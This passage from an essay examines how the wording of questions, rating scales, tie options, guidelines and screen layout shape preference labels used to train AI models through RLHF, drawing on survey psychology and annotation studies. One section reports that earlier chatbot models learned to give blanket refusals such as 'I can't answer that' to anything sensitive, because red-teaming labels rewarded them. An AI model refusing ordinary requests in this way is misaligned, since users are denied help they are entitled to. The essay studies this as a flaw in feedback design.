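| Declines, explains the likely consequences and asks what happened | 5 | 1 | 4 |

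An annotator who compares the instructions with either refusal will call the instructions more harmful, and the reversed label correctly favours the refusal. But between the two refusals, the annotator may pick the longer one as more harmful, since it at least goes on discussing the plan. The reversed label then favours "I can't answer that", although the longer refusal is the better reply. In general, if A is the more harmful reply, reversing the label gives the right answer only when

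harm(A) − harm(B) > usefulness(A) − usefulness(B)

The inequality is true for the instructions and the short refusal (9 > 3) and false for the two refusals (1 > 5). The developer would have to ask which reply is better. Asking "Which reply is less harmful?" would not have helped, because the short refusal is also the correct answer to that question.

Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. Bai and colleagues report that many of their earlier models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They reasoned that a model could score very well on red-teaming prompts by saying little more than "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being helpful. They also found that reward models trained mainly on one of the two kinds of data did much worse than chance on the other, so a reply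 that wins on one question often loses on the other. The two tasks also used different kinds of prompt, so this result does not isolate the effect of wording.

The question also affected which replies annotators saw later, because each conversation continued from the reply the annotator had chosen. Red-teaming conversations therefore got steadily worse. Bai and colleagues believe that, as a result, for turns after the first, their models learned only what not to do and never what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request looks like. They had hoped for a model, nicknamed the "hostage negotiator", that could reason with users who make such requests.

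Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and they planned to have annotators choose the best reply in future. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the effect of wording by comparing the two questions on the same conversations. They had noticed in early versions that annotators sometimes found it confusing to choose the *least* harmful reply while trying to provoke harmful ones, which often led to errors. Changing the question to a positive one may therefore require changing the annotator's role too.

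The difficulty remains when a judge sees only one reply at a time. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) measures harmlessness by asking a judging model whether a reply is harmful, yes or no. A reply must be either harmful or not harmful, so asking the opposite question should simply reverse the answer. But both refusals in the tyre example would probably get a "no", so the answers would not show which was better.

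### Choosing the better and rejecting the worse

Even if annotators judge overall quality, asking which of two options is better may not be the reverse of asking which is worse. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir asked people to decide a custody case between two parents. Parent A was average in everything. Parent B had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. 64% chose B when asked which parent should get custody, and 55% chose B when asked which should be denied it. If the two questions were exact opposites, these figures would add up to 100%, but they add up to 119%.

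Shafir argued that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject, so an option with plenty of both is picked more often under both questions. Later replications have had mixed results. The international project Many Labs 2 found a small effect in the opposite direction on the custody problem, according to FORRT's replication record, *Choosing versus rejecting*. In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) gave all eight of Shafir's problems to 1,026 people. Two problems showed a similar effect to Shafir's, two showed the opposite and four showed none.

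In reply, Shafir and Cheek (2024) argued in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* that the descriptions were out of date. They asked people to rate each attribute and found that several that had once seemed neutral, such as average working hours, now seemed clearly good, so parent A was no longer bland. The effect returned when they wrote two new versions with updated attributes.

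| Custody experiment | Awarded custody to B | Denied custody to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir's original | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8% |
| Shafir and Cheek, first new version | 71% | 57% | 128% |
| Shafir and Cheek, second new version | 67% | 52% | 119% |

Shafir and Cheek registered their plans in advance and had over 550 participants in each study, so the new results are good evidence that the effect exists. They are weaker evidence that it is common, because both versions concern custody and Shafir and Cheek chose the attributes to elicit the effect.

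Chandrashekar and colleagues found support for a different explanation, *accentuation*. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* also defends it. On this view, people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to the differences between options when choosing. A generally attractive option would then win by more when people choose than when they reject. This could explain why B's lead shrinks, but it does not easily explain the first new version, in which most people chose B and most also rejected it.

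None of these experiments used chatbot replies, but two replies can differ in the same way as the options in the experiments. One might contain a brilliant explanation and a false claim, while the other is correct but dull. If Shafir is right, asking "Which reply is better?" will draw attention to the explanation, and asking "Which reply is worse?" will draw attention to the false claim. A developer who treated calling one reply worse as equivalent to calling the other better would be combining judgements made on different grounds.

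Tasks that ask for both the best and the worst output could run into this problem on a single screen. These tasks are efficient. Two clicks on four replies settle five of the six possible comparisons, because the best reply beats the other three and the middle two beat the worst. Developers may keep fewer of these comparisons. For the experiments on bias in RLHF in *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) had a language model rank four replies to each prompt, then trained only on the top reply against the bottom one. They point out that such comparisons show which reply is better but not why.

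Suppose half of annotators call a brilliant but flawed reply the best of four, and the other half call it the worst. It will win half of its comparisons and get a middling score from a reward model. A dull reply that nobody picks as best or worst will also get a middling score, since it beats the worst reply and loses to the best. If the developer keeps only the replies picked as best and worst, the dull one will not appear in the training data.

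## Answer scales and answer options

A rating scale would keep the dull reply in the data, because annotators would give every reply a score. But people decide what a score means partly from the numbers, labels and options on the screen, so they can give different answers on two scales that look interchangeable.

### Zero and minus five

In July 1988 a German polling institute asked 1,032 adults to rate how successful they had been in life on an eleven-step ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The steps were numbered from 0 to 10 for about half of them and from −5 to +5 for the rest. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports that 34% of the first group chose one of the bottom six steps, compared with 13% of the second. With both ladders scored from 0 to 10, the groups averaged 6.4 and 7.3 respectively.

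Schwarz and colleagues argued that the numbers on a scale change what its labels mean. Next to 0, "not at all successful" suggests an absence of success, but next to −5 it suggests failure. People may also dislike giving themselves a negative number in front of an interviewer, but Schwarz and colleagues doubted that this was the main reason for the shift in ratings. They found a similar shift when 101 students filled in an anonymous questionnaire, and it was not significantly smaller when students rated their parents.

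To test this, they had 22 other students read someone's answer about satisfaction with their health and guess how often that person had seen a doctor in the past month. The average guess was 2.2 visits when the answer was −4 on the scale from −5 to +5, and 1.0 when it was 1 on the scale from 0 to 10, although both are the second-lowest point. The sample was tiny, but the students had no reason to flatter themselves. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* reports that negative numbers also changed how 437 German adults rated politicians.

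If a developer labels the bottom of a scale "not at all helpful" and numbers it −5, some annotators will probably save the negative numbers for harmful replies and give 0 to a useless but harmless one. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same reply would belong at the bottom. Schwarz and colleagues advise researchers to start from zero when measuring how much of one quality something has, and to use negative and positive numbers for a pair of opposites. By that rule, a scale for one reply's helpfulness should start at zero, while a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" can run from −3 to +3.

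### Television and birthday parties

The range of the options also affects answers. In *Response scales* (1985), Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues asked 132 adults how much television they watched each day. One version had six options, from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other ranged from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". *Response Alternatives* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1990) reports that 16.2% of people said they watched more than two and a half hours on the first version and 37.5% on the second.

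Schwarz and Hippler explain this by the rules of ordinary conversation, in which people expect what a speaker says to be relevant. Respondents assume that the researcher chose the options for a reason and that the middle ones describe typical behaviour. Few people can remember and add up how much television they watch, so someone who considers themselves an average viewer may just choose an option near the middle.

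The original experiment could not show which version was closer to the truth. In *Design of Web Questionnaires*, Toepoel, Vis and colleagues (2006) repeated it online with a representative Dutch panel and added a version in which people typed their own number. They also asked about other activities.

| Reported behaviour | Low range | High range | Typed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2½ hours of television a day | 22.0% | 53.6% | 52.1% |
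| More than 17 birthday parties a year | 25.6% | 44.6% | 39.4% |

For television, the high range gave nearly the same result as typed answers, but for visits to the hairdresser, the low range came closer to the typed answers. A range therefore distorts answers most when it fits people's real behaviour badly, and a researcher may not know that behaviour in advance. The effect was weakest for days spent on holiday, which people can recall more directly. Toepoel and colleagues treat the typed answers as an unbiased benchmark, though people who type a number may also guess badly.

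Questions about AI behaviour can easily have the same problem. If organisers ask how many answers in a hundred should carry a warning, hardly anyone will have a figure in mind, so people will probably choose a lower one when the options run from "none" to "more than 5" than when they run from "up to 5" to "more than 50".

Annotators who rate quality from 1 to 7 could likewise take 4 to mean a typical reply, though there is some evidence that they don't always. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that annotators scored about 80% of replies above 4. The guidelines described 1 as terrible and 7 as perfect, which may have given annotators a firmer standard than the scale's midpoint.

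### How many points, and what to call them

Survey researchers have not settled on the best number of points for an answer scale. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* (DeCastellarnau, 2017) draws on 88 publications, some of which support five to seven points, some seven to ten, and some eleven, while others found no difference. Two-point scales usually do worse than longer ones because people can show the direction of their opinion but not its strength. On agreement scales, extra points stop helping after about five. On scales whose labels name the quality being rated, such as "good" and "bad", data quality seems to keep improving up to somewhere between seven and eleven points. Malhotra and Krosnick found that, on scales running between two opposites, seven points gave more accurate answers than three, five or nine. Graded comparisons between two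 replies also use this kind of scale.

A hundred-point scale is less precise than it looks. DeCastellarnau cites studies in which people rounded their answers to multiples of five. Hiding the numbers, as PRISM did, should discourage rounding, but it also removes one way for annotators to keep their scores consistent.

Most of the studies in the review found that answers were more reliable when every point had a label, though people were also more likely to agree and less likely to choose the extremes. But a vague label such as "often" can mean once a day to one person and once a week to another, and annotators could differ as much over "slightly better". Labels with a fixed meaning, such as "never" and "always", help people use the scale the same way. Examples can also fix the ends of a scale, as they did in PluriHarms, but annotators there still had to decide for themselves what 50 meant.

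### A middle option and a way out

When researchers add an explicit middle option, many more people choose it than volunteer it when it isn't offered. Schwarz and Hippler report mixed evidence on whether this changes the balance between the two sides. Schuman and Presser found that it did not, but Bishop described several cases in which it did. Any change in the balance depends on which way people in the middle lean when they have to choose.

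Suppose that 45 of 100 annotators prefer reply A, 25 prefer reply B, and 30 have no preference. With a tie option, A wins 64% of the votes that name a winner. Without one, A's share falls to 60% if the 30 with no preference split evenly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that drop would shrink the estimated quality gap between the replies by about a third. If all 30 instead choose B because it is longer, B wins 55 to 45.

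Researchers disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Some argue that it keeps answers from people with no real opinion out of the data. Others, including Krosnick, object that it gives people who have an opinion an easy way to avoid the effort of stating it. DeCastellarnau found no clear answer on whether the option improves data quality.

More people say they have no opinion when researchers ask whether they "have thought enough about the issue" than when researchers just ask whether they have an opinion. Schwarz and Hippler found that the stronger wording makes people expect hard questions that call for special knowledge. In one of their experiments, everyone who had said they had no opinion then answered a general question on the same subject. Schwarz and Hippler concluded that such screening hides real opinions. But people also gave firm opinions about the non-existent Public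 Affairs Act, so an answer given after "no opinion" doesn't prove that the person already held that opinion.

An annotation screen could offer "I can't judge this" and "these are equally good" as separate options for annotators who don't choose a reply, because a single "skip" button would mix the two reasons. The first is a sign that the developer should find a better-qualified annotator, while the second is a judgement about the replies.

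### What annotators with no preference have to answer

The simplest AI feedback screen shows two replies and asks which is better. An annotator with no preference still has to pick one, and that answer looks the same in the data as a strong preference. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, describe a related problem for annotators whose principles conflict. If a tired user asks for health advice, one reply may be more accurate and another more reassuring. Annotators who value both have to rank one above the other, and their choice does not show how close the decision was.

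Graded comparisons record some information about how strong a preference is. In 2023 Meta had annotators for its Llama 2 models choose one of two replies and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Annotators with no preference still had to choose a reply, but they could mark the choice as weak. Meta used these grades to train its reward model, requiring a wider gap between the two replies' scores when annotators had marked one as significantly better.

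*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a more recent example, presents 40,476 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. Annotators chose from six grades, from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"). There was no 0, so annotators who found two acceptable replies equally good had to call one slightly better. They could also mark both replies as invalid, and the researchers removed any pair that even one annotator marked this way. This keeps bad pairs out of the data, but the reward model does not learn that both replies were bad.

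The dataset contains some ties, although nobody could choose one. Three to five people judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three scores that agreed most and rounded the result. Scores of −1, −1 and 1, for example, average −0.33 and become 0, a tie. The researchers left these ties out of reward model training.

This procedure could turn indifference into an apparent preference. If nobody has a preference and everyone picks one of the two "slightly better" options at random, three annotators will all choose the same side a quarter of the time, and the data will show a slight preference. With four annotators, at least three will match in five cases out of eight. With five, at least three must match. The procedure will keep those three and discard the others, so every such pair will appear to have a winner on which three people agreed. A tie option would have let these annotators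 report that they had no preference.

A slider allows equal scores in principle, but PRISM participants could not see the numbers, so someone who liked two replies equally might easily have left the markers at 61 and 64. A developer who turns such scores into pairwise comparisons will record a win for the reply at 64 unless small gaps count as ties. In PRISM the small gap also affected the rest of the conversation, because the model with the highest score in the opening turn supplied all later replies (*PRISM-X*, 2026).

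Some feedback screens don't force people to state a preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows an early version of Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, with a button for a tie. Arena has also offered "both are bad", which separates two equally good replies from two useless ones. Users with no view can ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbot apps altogether. The resulting data then come only from people who felt strongly enough to click, and they may not be typical.

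### The same replies, rated and ranked

If a scale merely recorded an existing preference, the reply with the higher rating would also win a direct comparison. To test this, Bansal and colleagues had two groups of 13 annotators judge 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small and now old language model. One group rated each reply separately from 1 to 7. The other saw both replies and chose the better one or "equal". Both groups had the same guidelines, which asked them to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgement. Four people judged every item, and the researchers combined three of the four answers. They also had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, do both tasks for about 42,000 pairs.

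| Ratings compared with rankings | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two methods therefore disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, but most of these disagreements were minor, with a tie in one method and a preference in the other. Ties were more common in the ratings, partly because people gave many replies the top score of 7. Two replies that both get 7 are tied, even if anyone who sees them side by side can tell which is better.

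On the other hand, agreement of 40.6% is not much better than chance. If the two sets of human answers had been unrelated but had kept the same numbers of ties and wins, they would have agreed on about 33% of pairs. For GPT-3.5, chance agreement would have been about 38%.

Different people did the rating and the ranking, so it is hard to say how much of the human disagreement comes from the scale. People also disagreed when they used the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's rankings with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and rankings agree 63.1% of the time. The ratings and rankings each combined three answers, which should have made them steadier than one person's answers, so the method may still have had an effect, but probably a much smaller one than the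 headline figure suggests.

The GPT-3.5 results avoid this problem because the same model did both tasks, but they have another problem because the instructions differed. The researchers told GPT-3.5 to give a score based on overall quality when rating, and to choose the "preferred (least wrong)" output when ranking. GPT-3.5 also had no option for a tie. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when its choice changed.

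Bansal and colleagues also tried a mixed method, in which annotators saw two replies together and gave each a score from 1 to 7. These scores disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of pairs, even though the scale was the same. Seeing the alternative may therefore matter as much as the type of answer annotators are asked to give. A reply that lists six side effects of a drug can look complete until the annotator sees another that lists nine.

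Disagreements were more common when the replies were close in quality, as replies from a single model often are. In one case, people comparing two replies preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating them separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with denser replies doing better in ratings, so these cases do not support a general rule.

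### Effects on the trained model

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B produced 64 replies, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People then judged the chosen replies against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

When people compared replies directly, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with a reward model trained on ratings, and 45.1% with one trained on rankings. When people rated each reply separately and the researchers worked out the winner from the scores, the ratings-trained model raised the win rate by 5 points and the rankings-trained model by 4.3. A developer would conclude that rankings were clearly the better training data after testing only with comparisons, but would see almost no difference after testing only with ratings.

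The researchers conclude that each way of testing favours models trained on the same kind of feedback, but the evidence is stronger for rankings than for ratings. Models trained on rankings led by about 6 points when people made comparisons, while models trained on ratings led by less than 1 point when people gave ratings, which could easily be chance. The training feedback came from GPT-3.5, so the experiment does not show what would happen with human ratings and rankings.

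### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Psychologists found a similar conflict long before chatbots. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In one experiment, 173 students first chose between the bets in several pairs and later named a price for each bet on its own. Of these students, 73% put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. This is a *preference reversal*, in which the way someone expresses a preference changes which option ranks higher. A common explanation is that answering in dollars makes people pay more attention to the dollar amounts, and so to the $16 prize.

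This is stronger evidence than the disagreement between ratings and rankings of chatbot replies, because the same students did both tasks and the reversals mostly went one way. Careless answers would have produced more reversals in the other direction. Researchers could run a comparable test on AI feedback by having the same annotators rate and compare replies that differ in a known feature, then checking whether one method consistently favours that feature. Bansal and colleagues found that length, an obvious candidate, made no discernible difference to either ratings or rankings in their data.

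If reversals do occur in AI feedback, neither ratings nor comparisons are automatically correct. One reason to trust ratings is that a user normally sees only one reply. Comparisons make it easier to notice what a reply has left out, and they avoid differences in how people use scales.

### Two annotators and one slider

Suppose Ana and Ben score three replies on a slider from 1 to 100. Both think reply A is the best and reply C the worst. Ana is strict and uses much of the slider, while Ben is generous and stays near the top.

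| Reply | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 95 | 77.5 |
| B | 40 | 90 | 65 |
| C | 20 | 85 | 52.5 |

Because Ana and Ben both scored every reply, the averages keep the order they agree on. If only Ana had scored A and only Ben had scored C, C would have beaten A by 85 to 60, even though both consider A the best reply and C the worst.

Averaging can also go wrong when every annotator scores every reply. Say Ana gives reply D 70 and reply E 30, while Ben and a third annotator, Cleo, each give D 88 and E 93. Two of the three prefer E, but D has the higher average, 82 to 72, because Ana's 40-point gap outweighs the two 5-point gaps. That would be fair if Ana cared much more about the difference than the others did, but not if she just moves the slider further, and the scores alone can't be used to tell which is true.

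A common correction is to subtract each person's average from their scores and divide by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. On replies A, B and C, Ana's average is 40 and her standard deviation about 16.3, while Ben's are 90 and about 4.1. After the correction, both have scores of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. This is possible with PRISM because Kirk and colleagues linked every rating to an anonymous participant code, but not with a dataset that stores only the average for each reply.

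The correction assumes that the differences are a matter of style, but Ben may think all three replies are excellent, in which case the correction would erase his opinion. It also assumes that people have judged similar material. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so a participant who gave high scores may be generous or may have asked easy questions.

Whole groups of annotators can differ in the same way. In the NVIDIA dataset, one company's annotators handled general, scientific and coding prompts, and their combined judgements clustered around "better", at −2 and 2. Another company's annotators handled non-English prompts, and theirs clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its staff to give stronger verdicts, or that the second group had easier prompts on which the models differed less. The two groups never judged the same prompts,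 so it is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

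## Annotation guidelines and the layout of the task

The definitions and examples in an annotation guideline, the layout of the task on the screen, and the training annotators receive are all part of the question, because annotators take them in before they judge a reply and any of them can change the answer. For example, if one of the companies that annotated replies for NVIDIA trained its staff to give stronger verdicts, that training was part of the question they answered. Developers often want this kind of influence, which pollsters try to avoid.

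### When instructions should change answers

Whether the influence is a fault depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators can *extend* the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to consider. They can provide *evidence*, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have the *authority*, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system should behave. Each role calls for different questions and different ways of checking the answers.

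| Role | A question that suits it | Checking the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | See whether annotators agree with one another |
| Evidence about community opinion | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Disagreement is no sign of error, since communities disagree |
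| Authority for the public | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Disagreement is no sign of error, since there is no outside standard |

Suppose a company adds a definition of "offensive" that covers mild swearing, and annotators then flag more replies. If their job is to apply company policy, the definition has worked. The company can confirm this by labelling a sample itself and checking whether the annotators' labels have moved closer to its own. But if the company wants to know what most people find offensive, the definition has replaced the evidence with the company's opinion. And if the annotators are supposed to decide on the public's behalf, the company has taken part of the decision away from them.

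Some influences on labels are faults whatever role the annotators play. For example, nobody intends the labels to change when two buttons are swapped. Other influences are harmless even when annotators supply evidence. Explaining an unfamiliar slang term will alter some answers, but only by helping people understand what they are judging.

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT is a clear case of extension. In a passage Coyne quotes, its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers also chose annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with them, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement both for comparing outputs and for flagging sensitive content.

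Coyne nevertheless thinks OpenAI left the role unclear. An annotator who has to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could apply company policy, community standards or a personal view, and the data would then mix all three. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often disagree, but does not test it. OpenAI's feedback survey is only weak evidence that the role was clear. All 19 annotators who answered agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, but the survey used an agree/disagree statement, and people can find an instruction clear while understanding it differently. A split-ballot experiment would be a better test. Researchers could ask a random half of annotators which reply best fits company policy, and the other half which reply most people would prefer.

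### Definitions and priorities

Definitions determine what counts towards each label. OpenAI told its annotators that a helpful output follows the user's intention, uses clear language and does not ramble, which should have counted against long replies. It put a warning against bad real-world advice under "harmless", though the warning could equally have gone under "helpful" or "truthful". The choice of heading matters when one quality outranks another, because the same fault then carries more or less weight depending on where it is listed.

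OpenAI changed that ranking during the project. It told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but for the final evaluations it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more. Annotators could still favour a much more helpful output if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not in a high-stakes domain such as medicine or law.

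Suppose reply A is clear and practical but contains a small error, while reply B is accurate but vague. If the user wants to remove a wine stain, annotators should prefer A under both rules. If the user asks about combining two medicines, they should prefer A under the training rule and B under the evaluation rule. A reward model would then learn to favour a kind of reply that evaluators later marked down. The researchers disclosed the change and were looking for ways to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness during training, for example through refusals, without making the model refuse innocent requests. Neither rule distorts the data if the annotators' job is to apply OpenAI's judgement. But anyone who called the results "human preferences" would have to explain which rule the annotators were following.

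Annotators at first judged whether an output was "potentially harmful", which forced them to speculate about how people would use it. The team replaced this question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

Anthropic gave its annotators more freedom. Chalkidis (2025) describes in *Decoding Alignment* how Bai and colleagues explained helpfulness and harmlessness with a few good and bad examples, but mostly let annotators interpret the terms as they saw fit, hoping for diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd". Coyne counts this as evidence rather than extension, but notes that a Slack channel for discussing hard cases reintroduced the researchers' own views. Annotators had no rule for trading helpfulness against harmlessness, probably because the two were annotated in separate tasks. The researchers made that trade-off later,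 when they decided how many prompts of each kind to use in training.

Annotators for Sparrow, a 2022 DeepMind chatbot, checked replies against specific rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". A narrow question leaves less room for interpretation, and annotators do not have to weigh one rule against another. But the developer has to decide how much each violation counts. And Balagopalan and colleagues found that people asked whether a rule was broken give different answers from people asked about the underlying facts.

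A more recent guideline, from the *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) project on models that handle images as well as text, separates the qualities more sharply. Raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 and must ignore safety, ethics and any effort to discourage harmful behaviour. Simple refusals rarely get more than 0. In the case of the user who wanted to slash an ex-partner's tyres, raters following this guideline would give full instructions a high score and "I can't answer that" a 0. The longer refusal might get a 1 for its explanation. Annotators who interpret "helpful" for themselves, as Anthropic's did, might well rank the longer refusal first. A developer who merged helpfulness labels from two such projects would be combining answers to different questions.

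### Examples and edge cases

People may learn more from a guideline's examples than its writer intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets that crowdworkers had written to test how well models understand language. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions followed a few simple patterns, such as starting with "How long", and about 61% of what the workers wrote followed the same patterns. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples and 59% of the workers' questions began with "What is the name".

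Some patterns come from the subject, since "How long" is an obvious way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore had ten people write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. "How long" accounted for 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For the other task, "What is the name" accounted for 32% with examples and 8% without. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the examples seem to explain part of the pattern.

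The copying also mattered for models. Parmar and colleagues trained language models only on items that followed the patterns, then tested them on items that did not. On the six datasets where they tried two sizes of the same model, the smaller version scored on average about 16% lower on these items than on items that followed the patterns, and the larger one 8% lower. Training on all the items reduced these gaps to about 10% and 3%. The items outside the patterns may have been harder, so copying need not account for the whole gap.

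Annotators who compare replies write nothing, so they cannot copy an example in this way, but an example could still mislead them. If every "better" reply in a guideline happens to use bullet points, some annotators will probably treat bullet points as a sign of quality. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each annotator a different random selection of examples from a growing pool.

Other examples show annotators how to label borderline cases. The tutorial that Kern and colleagues wrote for their hate speech experiment included a tweet that used a racist team name to object to it. Annotators learned that such a tweet is offensive but not hate speech. One such ruling can change the label of every tweet that quotes a slur to condemn it.

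Guidelines can also contradict themselves. The same tutorial defined offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", but another of its examples contained both hate speech and offensive language. Annotators who followed the example would sometimes give a tweet both labels, which the definition rules out. Instructions for rating toxic text, reproduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, have a similar flaw. OpenAI told annotators to rate how plausibly an output continued a sentence, using a scale from 0 to 2, but then described points 1, 4 and 7. It later gave 2 as the score for a plausible output, though on a scale from 1 to 7, a 2 would mean that the output was hardly plausible.

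Developers often discover such problems only after annotation has begun. OpenAI's researchers amended their instructions when they proved confusing or inconsistent, and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. *Writing great instructions*, by the data company Mercor, warns that newcomers struggle to catch up when clarifications exist only in a chat channel. If the developer keeps no record of versions, a dataset may combine answers to several versions of a question, and nobody can later separate them.

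### One task in five layouts

Kern and colleagues kept the guideline the same and changed only the layout. They collected three annotations of each of 3,000 tweets in each of five layouts. One layout put both labels on a single screen, where annotators could tick hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Two others used a separate screen for each label, and annotators answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next. In the remaining two, annotators went through all their tweets for one label and then saw the same tweets again for the other.

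Kern and colleagues then trained a separate BERT classifier on each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets, and tested each classifier on the other 750 tweets using the labels from all five layouts. They repeated the training ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of a classifier's success rates on tweets with the label and tweets without it. Random guessing would score 50%.

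| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Tweet by tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Tweet by tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Two rounds, hate speech first | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| Two rounds, offensive first | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

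The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. Annotators may have ticked one label and moved on without considering the other. Seeing the labels side by side may also have made them seem more different. The contradictory definition could have added to this, since the single screen most directly reminded annotators that the two labels were supposed to differ. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and Kern and colleagues regret not including a single screen with the labels in reverse order.

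Some of the differences are more secure than others. Kern and colleagues report that annotators who worked tweet by tweet found significantly less hate speech when that question came second, with a t value of 5.93. But the gap is only 1.4 points. Treating every label as independent, the formula for the standard error gives a z value of about 2.1, and allowing for clustering should normally lower it. As a rough guide, clustering multiplies the standard error by

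√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of labels per annotator, here about 49, and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same annotator. If ρ is just 0.05, the standard error is 1.8 times as large and z falls to about 1.1. Comparing the same tweets across layouts recovers some precision, but probably not enough to explain the reported value. The 6.7-point gap in hate speech labels between the single screen and the two-round layout that began with hate speech is much safer, with a z value above 5 even after this adjustment.

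The classifiers differed less than the labels did. The classifier trained on single-screen labels was the least accurate at recognising offensive language, by 2 to 3 points. For hate speech, it came fourth on balanced accuracy but first on a measure of how well a classifier ranks tweets regardless of the cut-off. Kern and colleagues conclude that no layout was clearly best.

They also tested each classifier on the labels from each layout separately. If the classifiers had learned different concepts from the layouts, each should have done best on labels from its own layout, but this did not happen. The layout may have changed how readily or consistently annotators applied a label more than what they meant by it. However, three annotations per tweet leave a lot of noise, which could hide a modest difference in meaning. The layout of the test labels often affected the scores more than the layout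 of the training labels. A developer could therefore change a classifier's measured accuracy just by collecting the test labels differently.

### Order, fatigue and position

In the two-round layouts, annotators used each label less often when it came in the second round. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that label came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the shares were 33.5% and 31.8%. Kern and colleagues suspect that annotators were tired or bored by the second round, but they did not test this. People may also find a tweet less shocking the second time they read it. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving annotators new tweets in the second round.

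Kern and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues from 2022. When hate speech came first, annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hateful and 35.4% as offensive. When offensive language came first, they marked 39.3% as hateful and 33.8% as offensive. Kern and colleagues describe the second result as the converse of the first, but the figures don't support that, because only the hate speech label was more common when it came first. The effect of the single screen also differed between the two experiments. In the earlier one, it produced *more* offensive labels (40.0%) than either version with two screens. Layout seems to matter, but the direction of its effect in one task is a poor guide to its direction in another.

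When annotators compare two replies side by side, the position of a reply can affect how often they choose it. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer reply A, but 10% of annotators always pick the reply on the left, whichever they prefer. A's share of the votes will be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 73%, when it is on the left and 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, when it is on the right. If software assigns the sides at random, A will get 68% on average. Randomising removes the advantage of being on the left, but A's measured lead is still too small. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the estimated quality gap between the replies shrinks by about 11%.

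A developer who records which side each reply was on can measure this position bias. The difference between A's results on the left (73%) and on the right (63%) equals the share of annotators who always pick the left minus the share who always pick the right. If a company always puts its new model's replies on the left, the model will appear better than it is.

### What principles leave to the annotator

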